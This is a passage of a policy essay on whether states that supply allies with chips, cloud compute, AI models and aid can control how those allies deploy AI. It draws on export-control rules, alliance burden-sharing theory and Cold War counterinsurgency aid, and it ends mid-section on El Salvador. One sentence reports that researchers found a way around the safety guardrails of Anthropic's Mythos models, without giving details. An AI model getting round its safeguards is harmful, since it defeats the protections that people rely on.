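# Can States That Fund Allied AI Programs Control How They Are Deployed?

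## What patrons supply and what control over deployment would mean

Training and running advanced artificial intelligence takes specialised chips, large data centres and skilled engineers, and few countries have enough of all three. The United States is in the strongest position and supplies friendly governments with much of what they lack, along with money, military software and intelligence. A patron is a state that gives another state, its client, money, technology or protection that the client cannot easily get elsewhere. A client of the United States may be a treaty ally, such as Japan, or a looser partner, such as the United Arab Emirates.

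Patrons usually want something in return for their support. Leverage is a patron's ability to change what a client does by giving support, withholding it or threatening to withhold it. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, described a camp in Washington that wants to use AI exports as leverage to extract geopolitical and technological concessions. Rival camps would rather keep the technology within a small group of allies or spread American products as fast as possible. Whether the bargaining works is a separate question. A patron controls deployment if it gets its client to use AI, especially in war, differently from how the client would otherwise have used it. It does not have control if the client merely promises to do what it had already planned, or signs a condition and does not keep it.

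### Five kinds of support

Patrons provide roughly five kinds of support for an AI program. The most useful distinction is between support they provide once and support they must keep supplying, because a patron can simply stop ongoing support but would have to get back anything it had already delivered.

Money is the simplest kind of support. A government may fund a client's data centres and weapons programs through grants, loans, or investment. The patron cannot in practice recover an instalment once the client has spent it, so any leverage comes from being able to withhold the next one. Money is also hard to tie to a purpose. A grant for air defence frees the client's own budget for other things, perhaps including a targeting system that the patron would never have paid for.

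AI chips are processors that carry out many calculations at once, and the processing power they provide is usually called compute. A patron that sells chips under an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient abroad, can choose the buyer and set terms. After delivery, the client can generally run the chips without the patron's consent. The client will still want spare parts, software updates and, before long, faster chips, so even a one-time sale leads to a slow flow of further supplies.

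Compute a client rents from a cloud operator is a flow from the start. The chips stay in the operator's data centre, and the client's engineers use them over a network. If the operator closes the account, the client immediately loses access to the chips but keeps anything it has already downloaded.

Whether a supplier can withdraw a model or other software depends on how it is delivered. A model consists largely of weights, a huge set of numbers that a computer has adjusted in training. A client that receives the weights has a permanent copy. If the developer keeps them on its own servers and answers the client's requests over the internet, it can cut off access.

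The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a patron can cut off access to AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter on 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies' cyber capabilities as stunted by the loss of access. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restored access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations and reserved the right to change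 the list "at any time". *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that users' access to both models would start to return on 1 July. The episode is good evidence that a patron can cut off access, but weak evidence that it would use this power against an ally, because the order went to an American company and no client's conduct had provoked it.

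Intelligence and technical integration are also flows, and they often lose their value quickly. A satellite image of a moving column is of little use the next day. Integration means that the client's systems depend on the patron's networks, data or engineers, so cutting the link soon hurts the client. It can also hurt the patron, because data often travels in both directions.

### From chip to use

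Before a chip affects a battlefield, a manufacturer makes it, an operator installs it in a data centre with thousands of others, and a developer uses the data centre to train a model. Then somebody, perhaps a ministry or an army unit, uses the model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call making the model "development" and using it "deployment".

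An outside state has the most control at the start of this chain. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can count them and withhold them from a buyer. Large clusters use enough power to be detectable, and a few firms dominate the key steps of chip production. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are far easier to copy and share. The Netherlands, like the United States, has some control over the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only provider of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

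A data centre's operator decides whom to serve. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud operators act as intermediaries for regulators, securing systems, keeping records and helping to enforce rules. A model's developer can refuse a customer or filter requests, but only while it alone holds the weights. Once a soldier is using the system, a distant patron can rely on little more than contract terms, any logs the supplier keeps, and persuasion.

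Using chips to control military use has two further problems. First, a trained model is a file, so a patron that cuts off compute after training may prevent the next model, but the client can keep running the current one on whatever hardware it has. Second, some military systems need little compute. Sastry and colleagues concede that small-scale uses will probably need other kinds of governance, and they give specialised military AI as an example.

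### Diversion, military use and safety practice

A government that talks about "safeguards" on exported AI may have any of three aims, and it can achieve one while making no progress on the others.

Preventing diversion means controlling who has supplied technology by stopping it from passing to anyone the supplier did not approve. American chip rules are mostly about this. For example, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chips for data centres that supply significant compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect in November and was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses chip exports.

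To limit military use, a patron needs a use condition, a term that sets what the approved recipient may do with the technology. The United States has end-use controls, but the ones CSIS describes cover weapons of mass destruction and, since October 2022, the production of advanced chips in China. They are meant to keep capabilities from adversaries, so they are a poor template for limiting which targets a friendly army's software may select. A client could keep every chip in the approved building, supply no Chinese customers, and still run a targeting program that its patron finds appalling.

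Safety practice is how a developer or operator tests, secures and limits an AI system to prevent serious harm. A patron's support may even undermine its own aims in this area. According to Winter-Levy, advocates of tight control argue that exporting large clusters and advanced model weights lets more states join the race to powerful AI, leaves every competitor less room for careful testing, and gives Washington less say over how the technology develops. Nobody has yet tested this forecast, but if it is right, these effects would begin on delivery, whatever terms the patron attached.

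The aims overlap in places. Guarding weights against theft prevents diversion and is also good safety practice. Both were at issue in the June 2026 episode. According to press accounts, researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails, and the Commerce Department based its letter partly on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. By 26 June, Axios reported, Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models. The cut-off therefore seems to have won a concession on safety practice within two weeks, but from a company under American law, which is much easier to pressure than a sovereign state.

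### Licences, reexports and goods made abroad

BIS regulates goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS decides licence applications according to a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means that applicants should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions.

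BIS's guide *What is a reexport?* defines a reexport as the shipment of an item covered by these rules from one foreign country to another. If a firm in Bangkok resells American chips to a firm in Hanoi, the sale may need the US government's permission even though no American takes part.

The rules also cover many goods that have never been in the United States, some of them because of the American parts they contain. A product made abroad is covered if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to a country that Washington designates a supporter of terrorism. A foreign machine worth $200,000 is therefore covered if it contains $60,000 of these parts (30 per cent), but with $40,000 (20 per cent) it is covered only if it is going to one of those countries. For some items there is no minimum share, and any controlled American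 content is enough.

For advanced AI chips, a second route matters more. The foreign direct product rule covers a chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The version for advanced computing in BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, applies to chips "destined to any location worldwide", so a chip made in Taiwan can be subject to American rules on its way to a buyer in Europe. Whether the buyer needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user, but the rule gives Washington the option of requiring one. CSIS found that no American ally has a meaningful equivalent, so other patrons have much less control over products made in foreign factories.

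Export controls were designed for shipments and are hard to apply to rented compute. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to give the bureau power over remote access, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The November rule affects rented compute indirectly, by restricting the chips that go into the data centre.

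### Ten thousand chips, owned or rented

Suppose the client is Thailand, a US treaty ally, and a Thai company wants 10,000 advanced AI chips. In November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement on these chips for Thailand and four other countries, citing the risk of diversion.

The seller needs a licence, and American leverage is greatest before BIS grants it. BIS can refuse, or it can set terms on where the chips will be located and who may rent them. American control weakens once the chips arrive. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that selling physical chips gives control over the first destination but no direct control over redistribution. If the company sells a thousand chips across a border without permission, it breaks American law, but American officials have to discover the sale before they can seek fines or bar the company from receiving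 further American exports. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. None of these penalties would switch off the chips already in Thailand.

An American operator could instead buy the same 10,000 chips for its own data centre near Bangkok and rent them to the same Thai company. The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States, provided that the exporter meets reporting terms. Washington would lose the chance to set conditions through a licence application, but it would gain an operator that is subject to American courts, has records of its customers and can close an account in minutes.

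Washington's legal power to make the operator do so is less certain. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule covers later changes of use, so a data centre that begins to supply significant compute to Chinese companies needs a licence, whoever owns the chips. That provision does not restrict what the Thai army runs on them. The Senate's version of the remote access bill would not do so either, because it covers only users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS. To stop a friendly ministry from using rented chips in a particular way, Washington might have to rely on the operator's terms of service and willingness to lose the customer.

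Where the chips are located matters as much as who owns them. Winter-Levy reports the worry that a host government could seize data centres on its soil, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. If the American operator kept the chips in Oregon and served Thailand over a cable, Thailand would have no data centre to seize. For the same reason, a client that worries about being cut off will want to own the chips and keep them in its own territory.

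### Four questions to put to every case

How much control a patron gets from any such arrangement depends on the client, the patron and the demand. A client that doesn't need the support, because it can buy a substitute or has stockpiled enough to wait, will not give in to a threat to withhold supply. The threat itself can also reduce the client's need. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries to grow, and opponents of chip controls expect a similar result. In late 2024 Winter-Levy judged that China could not make enough leading chips for its own use, let alone for export, and warned that this might not last.

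When the client owns the chips, the patron depends on inspections, the client's own reports or spying to learn how they are used. A cloud operator knows who is paying and how many chips they are using, but it may know almost nothing about the work itself, particularly when the customer is a defence ministry that insists on secrecy.

A patron's threat to cut off a client changes little if both sides know that carrying it out would do the patron too much harm. The patron can lose sales, intelligence and goodwill, and in wartime the client might lose a battle that the patron wants it to win. A client that understands this has reverse leverage, meaning that it can extract support or tolerance because the patron needs it or fears losing it.

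Some demands are easier to check than others. The November rule defines significant compute as more than 12,000,000 units of a standard measure of chip performance, added up across linked data centres, and an auditor can calculate that total. A promise to use AI responsibly is too vague to audit. Many of the demands that matter most in war are more specific than that but still hard to check. If a human must approve every strike, for example, the log will show an approval whether the officer studied the target or just pressed the button, so an outsider who reads it afterwards can't tell which happened.

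## Burden-sharing theory and the research on military aid

American presidents have complained about their allies' defence spending since the 1950s. Since roughly 1960, according to the Cato Institute (2023), the United States has accounted for about 36 per cent of its alliances' combined GDP but more than 61 per cent of their defence spending. Economists have tried to explain why the burden is so uneven, and political scientists have asked whether governments that take American weapons and money do what Washington wants in return. Hardly any of this research is about AI, but a government deciding whether to pay for a data centre or obey a use condition faces much the same incentives.

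### Why the largest ally pays the most

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) sought to explain the large American share of NATO's costs by national interest, whereas some Americans at the time attributed it to their country's better morals. They treated the security an alliance produces as a public good, meaning that its supplier cannot feasibly exclude those who don't pay, or that serving one more beneficiary costs little or nothing. For example, once NATO was defending West Germany and France, defending Belgium as well cost almost nothing extra.

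A government in such an alliance counts the defence its allies have already bought, and buys more until another unit is worth less to it than the unit's price. Suppose, for example, that a large ally values Q units of shared protection at 9 ln Q and a small ally values them at ln Q, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit is then worth less than the one before, and every unit costs 1.

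When Q units are available, an extra unit is worth about 9/Q to the large ally and 1/Q to the small one. If each unit costs 1, the large ally would buy 9 units on its own, and the small ally would buy 1. In an alliance, the large ally still buys 9. The small ally gets the benefit of those 9 units for free and buys none, because another unit is worth only about a ninth of its price to it. But an extra unit is worth 10/Q to the two allies together, so the best total for them jointly is 10 units. The alliance therefore ends up one unit short, and the large ally pays the full cost while receiving nine-tenths of the benefit.

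The shortfall is small here only because one ally dominates. If ten equal allies each valued the good at 1 ln Q, they would buy one unit between them, although the joint optimum would still be 10 units. When one ally is willing to pay far more than the others, it bears an unfair share of the cost, but the alliance gets fairly close to the protection it needs.

Olson and Zeckhauser's solution is for allies to split the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as the benefit. If the large ally pays 90 per cent of every unit and the small ally 10 per cent, the large one buys until 9/Q equals 0.9 and the small one until 1/Q equals 0.1, so both now want 10 units.

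They tested the theory on the 14 NATO members for which they had 1964 figures, ranking them by the size of their economies and by the share of national income they spent on defence. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, and was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal fitted the pattern badly, with the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest rate of spending, at 7.7 per cent.

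### When spending also brings private benefits

Portugal raised its extra troops to keep Angola, though they may also have added to NATO's strength. Olson and Zeckhauser treated such private benefits as a qualification, and later economists built a model around them. In this joint-product model, one purchase yields both shared deterrence and benefits that only the buyer enjoys, such as control of a colony or a patrolled coastline. The more of the benefit a country keeps for itself, the less reason it has to free-ride, or rely on protection that others pay for. In the example above, the small ally will buy a unit of its own once the private benefit covers the other eight-ninths of the price.

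The NATO correlation could reflect either free-riding or private motives. *Free-riding in alliances* points out that larger countries have broader military interests, so they would probably spend more even if no ally were taking advantage of them. That study looks at growth in spending instead of its level. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, also used changes in military spending, but tested the theory far more widely, on 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. Members with a small share of their alliance's GDP showed little sign of free-riding. This may be because security is less of a public good than the theory assumes, or because allies bargain over who pays.

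Free-riding may still happen where tests of this kind miss it. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* found that countries in dense networks of defence agreements put less effort into defence, an effect that does not appear when researchers study countries in pairs. Some of that reduction may be efficient, because countries that coordinate their policies can get the same protection for less. Either way, economic size seems to be a poor predictor of which countries will free-ride.

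### Military AI and safety research

An ally that builds a targeting system or a drone fleet keeps most of the benefit. Its partners gain a little from its added strength, but the ally decides where the drones fly. The joint-product model therefore implies that the ally will want to fund much of the work itself.

Safety research is closer to a pure public good. If a laboratory in Seoul publishes a better way to test whether an AI system will behave dangerously, developers in every other country can use it for free, and their populations become safer. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay. The model predicts that allies will fund military AI fairly readily and underfund safety research.

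That prediction is too broad, because some safety work gives the state that funds it a private benefit. Armies will pay to prevent their software from mistaking their own vehicles for the enemy's. The shortfall should be worst for work on harms that would fall mostly on other countries, such as a third party stealing a dangerous model. Nobody seems to have checked any of this against AI budgets.

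If the prediction is right, a patron that wants more safety research would do better to fund the research directly or match the client's spending, as in the 90/10 split. If it gives a grant instead, the client can cut its own spending by the same amount. Matching works only if the patron can tell real safety research from ordinary product testing that a client has relabelled to get the money.

All of this concerns how much allies spend and has very little to do with who decides how they use what they have bought. In the worked example, the large ally pays for everything but gains no say over the small one.

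In a footnote, Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that an ally might supply additional forces in return for more influence over alliance policy, or give way on policy so that others will pay more. Influence would then come from a bargain, and they expected small allies to bargain rather well. A large country loses more by withholding its contribution, because it values the common defence more highly, and gains less from winning the bargain, because the small ally has so little to add. Signing a treaty further weakens the large country's bargaining position, because it can no longer threaten to leave the small one undefended.

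### Paying into a joint AI project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) applies cost-sharing directly to AI. One of its proposals is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would develop the most advanced models together. The chips, data centres and power plants could cost hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars, and allies could take on part of the debt. They could also contribute things the United States lacks, including Dutch chipmaking equipment, Taiwanese chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia.

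Belfield considers three ways for the members to make decisions: by consensus, by simple majority, or by votes weighted by contribution, roughly as at the International Monetary Fund. Any of the three could lead to deadlock or let the other members outvote Washington. Belfield therefore thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and notify or consult the other members. The computing clusters would be in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. Belfield compares this arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter aircraft program, in which allies have limited access and the United States gets first use of the most advanced capabilities.

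The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, is a harsher precedent. Britain and Canada shared research and sent some of their scientists, but they had no part in the decisions and could not get access to the bomb after the war.

In this design, whoever held the machines would control the joint model, and large contributors would have their views heard. The United States would have firm control because the model would always stay in its possession. It would not gain comparable control over any AI the allies built at home.

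Belfield also expects the project to be safer than a purely American one, because allies would demand evidence and consultation before any risky step. But if the allies have no vote, they can restrain Washington only by objecting or leaving. Belfield thinks they could plausibly threaten to start a rival project with their own chip suppliers, but admits that this is a weak alternative for East Asian countries that rely on American protection against China. Such an ally might contribute heavily and still have no practical way to stop a deployment it thought reckless.

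### When a client complies

Leverage is easier to analyse as a bargain over one particular demand. Suppose a patron tells its client to stop using an AI system in a certain way or lose its support. Complying costs the client something, perhaps slower operations or an embarrassing climbdown. Defying the patron costs it nothing unless the patron finds out and then goes through with the threat. A client that weighs the two will comply when

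*cost of complying < chance of detection × chance of a cut-off if detected × loss from the cut-off*

A client that depends heavily on its patron can still have reason to defy it, because the expected loss from defiance also depends on the chances of detection and of a cut-off. Suppose, using invented figures, that client A relies on its patron for everything and would lose 100 if the support stopped, but would lose 10 by complying. It puts the chance of detection at 50 per cent and, because the patron needs its help in a war, the chance of a cut-off after detection at only 10 per cent. Its expected loss from defiance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100, or 5, which is less than the loss from complying, so it defies.

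Client B has other suppliers, so it would lose only 30 if its patron cut it off. Like A, it would lose 10 by complying. Its patron has good inspectors (a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation) and little to lose by ending the aid (an 80 per cent chance of a cut-off after detection). B's expected loss from not complying is 0.9 × 0.8 × 30, or 21.6. This is more than 10, so B complies, although it depends on its patron far less than A does.

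Better inspection would barely help with client A. Even if detection were certain, A's expected loss from not complying would rise only to 10, the same as its loss from complying. The patron has to make its threat more believable or ask for less.

The inequality has at least one practical gap, because it assumes that a client that complies will keep its support. If the client expects the patron's next government to end the support anyway, complying does little to protect it. The client therefore has to believe both the patron's threat to cut off support if it defies the patron and the patron's promise to continue support if it complies.

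Patrons and clients also tend to deal with each other for years, which should help the patron, because it can punish defiance one year by reducing support the next. Powell found that this kind of enforcement tends to break down when a patron wants its client to resolve a problem. A government that defeats the rebels on its territory removes its patron's reason for paying, so it may prefer to leave them undefeated. A rule that a human must review every strike has no such end point, so the threat of reduced support may work better there, provided the patron can observe whether the client follows the rule.

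### What American military aid bought between 1990 and 2004

Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, tested whether governments that receive more American military aid cooperate more with the United States. They measured cooperation from 1990 to 2004 using events data, which are coded records of what governments do to and for one another. They controlled for how closely each government's preferences already matched Washington's, to avoid crediting aid with cooperation that would have happened anyway.

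They compared three models of what aid does:

- **Arms for Influence:** more aid brings more cooperation, and Washington rewards friends and cuts off governments that defy it.
- **Lonely Superpower:** governments that depend heavily on the United States defy it in order not to look like its puppets.
- **Reverse Leverage:** large amounts of aid are a sign that the United States needs the recipient, for bases, oil or intelligence perhaps, and the recipient knows it can ignore American wishes.

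The results mostly fitted the third. With limited exceptions, more aid was associated with less cooperation, and governments that received aid cooperated less than governments that got none. Washington also did the opposite of what a carrot-and-stick policy would require. Aid tended to fall after a recipient became more cooperative and often rose after it became less so. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, a summary of the findings for policymakers, adds that some countries did become more cooperative as their aid grew, though formal allies were less likely to do so.

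The obvious objection is that causation may run the other way, with Washington spending more on governments that are already difficult. The study's second result shows that something like this does happen. Sullivan and colleagues tried to account for it by estimating both directions of influence at once. They also used a Heckman selection model, because the United States does not choose its recipients at random. Pakistan, for example, gets aid because it borders Afghanistan and has nuclear weapons, which would complicate its relations with Washington even if it had never received a dollar. The reliability of these corrections depends on how well the researchers have explained the way aid is allocated.

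Later research has looked for changes in aid that a recipient could not have caused. A Cato Institute study of 173 countries between 1968 and 2014 used shifts in American military aid to other parts of the world. This design better isolates the effect of aid, but the study measures anti-American terrorism, not cooperation, so it cannot settle whether aid makes recipients more cooperative.

Brekhov's *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) poses a more awkward challenge. It accepts that aid and cooperation are negatively correlated but offers an innocent explanation. Brekhov models conditional aid as an unwritten insurance contract in which the patron steadies the client's income. The patron gives more aid when the client is short of money and can do little in return, and less when the client has more of its own to spend on what the patron wants. The correlation is therefore negative even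 though both sides are keeping the bargain. In the model, an efficient deal between governments with conflicting interests also lets the client spend some of the aid on its own purposes. Brekhov illustrates the model with Pakistan and Yemen after the attacks of September 2001, which critics cite as proof that such aid is wasted.

This theoretical argument does not show that Pakistan was keeping a bargain, but it does show that the 2011 correlation alone cannot prove that leverage fails. The correlation also concerns cooperation in general, whereas a patron often wants one specific thing. Georgia sent 2,000 soldiers to Iraq after a large increase in American aid. The safest reading of Sullivan and colleagues is that a large aid budget doesn't buy general obedience, and that for most of the period Washington was not trying to use aid as a reward.

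### Which side needs the other more

Reverse leverage belongs in the middle of the compliance inequality, where it lowers the client's estimate of the chance of a cut-off. Dalton (2016), in *Smart Conditions*, puts the two sides' needs next to each other. In Dalton's terms, a donor is vulnerable when it has other strategic interests in the client that a quarrel would endanger. A recipient is vulnerable when it depends on the donor's support and cannot get it elsewhere. Dalton picked one case for each combination:

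| Case | Donor's vulnerability | Recipient's vulnerability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Egypt, 2011–2013 | High | Low | Little leverage |
| United States and El Salvador, 1980–1992 | High | High | Mixed |
| United States and Rwanda, 2012 | Low | Low | Mainly a signal to other governments |
| United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, 2007 | Low | High | Changed behaviour |

Egypt shows that a patron can withhold a lot of equipment and still fail to get the changes it wants. After the army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, the Obama administration withheld 20 F-16 fighters, 10 Apache helicopters, 20 Harpoon missiles and kits for 125 tanks, and asked for progress towards an elected civilian government. But it also wanted Egypt's help against militants in Sinai and feared for the peace treaty with Israel. Congress exempted Egypt from the law that stops aid after a coup, and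 let the most urgent aid continue. Egypt's rulers regarded the annual $1.3 billion in aid as payment for keeping the peace. They publicised their meetings with Russian defence officials, and repression in Egypt got worse.

Dalton suspects that the Russian option was never serious, given how much American equipment Egypt already had. If so, Egypt was more vulnerable than it appeared and won partly by bluffing, and the "low" in the table describes how vulnerable it seemed. The table has only one case in each row, and Dalton assessed the vulnerabilities after the outcomes were known, so it is more useful as a list of what to look for than as a test of the theory.

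A client can also make it harder for its patron to cut off weapons by complaining publicly of mistreatment. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, calls this tactic loyalty coercion. The patron worries that other allies will expect the same treatment, so it sends more weapons to prove its good faith. For this to work, the patron must believe that its treatment of one ally affects its credibility with others, and an audience must care how the client is treated. The client also needs a record of cooperation. In Spindel's Cold War cases, Taiwan succeeded and Pakistan, which had a poorer record, did not.

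Spindel's evidence is about clients getting more arms, not about how freely they can use them. Still, it suggests that the closest and most loyal allies may be the hardest to discipline, which is consistent with Sullivan and colleagues' finding that formal allies responded weakly to aid. Threatening to withhold AI chips from such an ally would alarm other governments that have built their plans around American chips.

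### "Someone else will"

American officials also often justify not setting conditions by saying that a rival will sell the weapons if the United States refuses. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) points out that this contradicts Washington's defense of arms sales as a source of influence. Influence requires some dependence, so if a client can easily replace American weapons, selling them gives Washington little leverage.

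In practice, changing suppliers is expensive. The buyer has to find a comparable weapon, pay for it without American grants, retrain its forces, find a new source of spare parts and make the new equipment work with the old. Pakistan has bought more weapons from China than from anyone else since the 1960s, and these purchases peaked when Washington suspended supplies, but for decades China could not offer equivalents of the most advanced American systems. Pakistan made narrow concessions to keep its American F-16s flying. An AI developer that had written its software for American chips would face similar costs if it had to move to chips from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative. The gap between American and Huawei chips could narrow, however, as it has between American and Chinese weapons.

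Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles despite American objections and lost its place in the F-35 fighter program. It then kept pressing Washington for F-16s, and as of early 2023 it had not activated the Russian system, for fear of further penalties. But Stimson also found it hard to identify any broader influence the United States had gained. Turkey continued to act against American wishes in Syria and to obstruct NATO business. Dependence seems to have restrained Turkey only where its supply of aircraft was directly at risk.

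Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that fear of Russian, Chinese and Iranian competition has led Washington to rely on persuasion when attaching conditions to aid would work better. The research is less clear on this point than Miller claims. Sullivan and colleagues studied how much aid governments received, not whether it came with conditions, and conditions produced a different result in each of Dalton's four cases. Walter Ladwig's research on American aid to governments fighting insurgents supports Miller's view more directly.

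Even a successful threat may weaken the next one. The American arms embargo on Turkey from 1975 to 1978 caused severe shortages and led the country to invest in its own arms industry, which has since helped to cut the foreign share of its military equipment from 70 per cent to 30 per cent. Stimson's analysis suggests that a full embargo forces a client that won't give in to look elsewhere for arms, while a narrow suspension tied to a specific demand is less likely to make switching worth the expense.

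## American aid to governments fighting insurgents: the Philippines, South Vietnam and El Salvador

During the Cold War the United States paid for much of the war effort of several friendly governments that were fighting communist-led rebels, and wanted a say in how they fought. American officials generally believed that corruption, rigged elections and brutal policing drove people to join the rebels, so they asked these governments for reforms. The governments often thought the reforms as dangerous as the rebellion, because a president who relied on landlords and loyal generals to stay in power could lose their support by accepting land reform and a professional army.

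In *The Forgotten Front* (2017), the political scientist Walter Ladwig compares three of these wars to find out when client governments did what Washington wanted. Washington could use inducement, giving support without conditions in the hope that the client would reciprocate, or conditionality, making support depend on the client first taking a specified action. Ladwig argues that influence comes from pressure and tight conditions, not from generous aid.

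Ladwig measured compliance by searching American archives for "influence events", in which Washington asked for a change of policy and the client at first refused. He found 26, and recorded which approach Washington then took and whether the client complied. Requiring an initial refusal sensibly excludes clients that merely agreed to what they had already planned. *The Forgotten Front (Book Review)* (Byers, 2018) summarises his finding that clients almost always complied when Washington attached conditions to its aid, and never when it only offered inducements.

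The amount of aid does not explain the difference. The figures below come from a conference draft, Ladwig's *Assisting Counterinsurgents* (2009).

| Client and year | American aid that year, in 2007 dollars | American advisers | Client's soldiers per adviser | Outcome of the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1952 | $271 million | 64 | 875 | Success |
| South Vietnam, 1963 | $634 million | 21,000 | 12 | Failure |
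| El Salvador, 1984 | $802 million | 55 | About 730 | Stalemate |

### The Philippines: one reform for each payment

Elpidio Quirino won the Philippine presidency in 1949 with the help of fraud and intimidation, which drove many of his opponents towards the Huks, a peasant and communist movement with about 15,000 guerrillas. The government fought the Huks with the Constabulary, a paramilitary police force that burned villages and had helped to rig the vote.

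In return for more military aid, Washington wanted its military mission to share in defence decisions, the armed forces to take over the Constabulary, and Quirino to appoint Ramon Magsaysay, a respected congressman, as defence secretary. American officials dealt with these demands one at a time, tying each to its own instalment of aid.

Quirino tried to get the aid without fully reforming the Constabulary. He agreed to reorganise it and then stalled. When that failed, he offered a partial reorganisation that left it under the Interior Ministry, which sided with the landlords. The Americans held back the aid until he carried out the whole reform in July 1950, and delivered a large shipment of supplies the next day. Magsaysay got his post soon afterwards. Economic aid was also conditional, and Manila received $50 million in April 1951 after it had balanced its budget and passed a minimum wage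 law.

Quirino had reason to take the threat seriously. China's communists had just defeated Chiang Kai-shek despite American support for him, and State Department officials warned against backing Manila so strongly that it would feel no need to act. The State and Defense departments gave him the same message, so he could not play one against the other. He once threatened to withdraw his troops from the Korean War, but the threat failed.

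By 1953 Washington had gone well beyond bargaining and secretly brokered Magsaysay's nomination as the opposition candidate for president. The CIA had also funded a group to monitor elections, and the American ambassador warned Quirino that Congress would end all aid to a government that took office through fraud. Magsaysay won by two to one, and by 1955 fewer than 1,000 Huks were still under arms. Some of the success therefore came from American help in replacing the client, rather than from getting the client to comply. The clearer evidence that conditions on aid worked comes from 1949 to 1951.

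### South Vietnam: a threat that Diem did not believe

President Ngo Dinh Diem governed South Vietnam through his family and a circle of fellow Catholics. Early in 1961 the Kennedy administration offered to pay for 20,000 more soldiers and 32,000 more members of a paramilitary guard. In exchange it asked Diem to bring other groups into the government, reduce corruption and restore a coherent chain of command in the army. Diem announced reforms but carried out few of them.

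The American ambassador, Elbridge Durbrow, wanted to hold back the aid. In March Washington replaced him with Frederick Nolting and instructed Nolting to win Diem's trust by assuring him of complete American support. Vice President Lyndon Johnson visited in May and publicly praised Diem. Washington then approved the extra troops without the reforms.

Ladwig calls what followed a "commitment trap". A patron that has staked its reputation on a client's survival would damage itself by leaving, and the client knows it. In the compliance inequality, such a public promise lowers the client's estimate of the chance that aid will be cut off. Sambaluk (2021), reviewing Ladwig's book *The Forgotten Front*, also singles out Kennedy's and Johnson's promises as having badly weakened later American threats.

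South Vietnam also shows that close observation cannot make up for a weak threat. By 1963 there was one American adviser for every dozen South Vietnamese soldiers, and Washington knew that Diem had not kept his political promises, but he had little to fear from being found out.

According to Byers, Washington tried to make aid conditional only twice under Diem. It first did so in late 1961, offering aircraft, helicopters and trainers in exchange for reforms. Diem objected that his country would not become a protectorate, and approached France and Taiwan for equipment. After Washington added $160 million, he signed an agreement to make specified reforms before the aid arrived. Washington then rushed in the aid and advisers without waiting for the reforms.

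The second attempt came in the autumn of 1963, after Diem's government had arrested nearly 1,500 Buddhist leaders in a day. Washington suspended a fund that paid for 40 per cent of South Vietnam's imports. It also withheld aid from the Vietnamese Special Forces, which Diem's brother commanded and used against dissidents, until they went to the front under the army's general staff. Diem's government gave way on the Special Forces in October, and Diem began to sound out the ambassador about other demands. Dissident generals killed him on 2 November, so nobody knows how much more he would have conceded.

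### El Salvador: four changes of approach

El Salvador is the best test of the three because Washington switched between the two approaches during the same war. Between 1980 and 1990, the US provided just over $1 billion in military aid and about $3 billion in economic aid, according to GAO's *Military Assistance Has Helped Counter but Not Overcome the Insurgency* (1991), an audit for Congress. The rebels, the FMLN, were an alliance of five Marxist groups.

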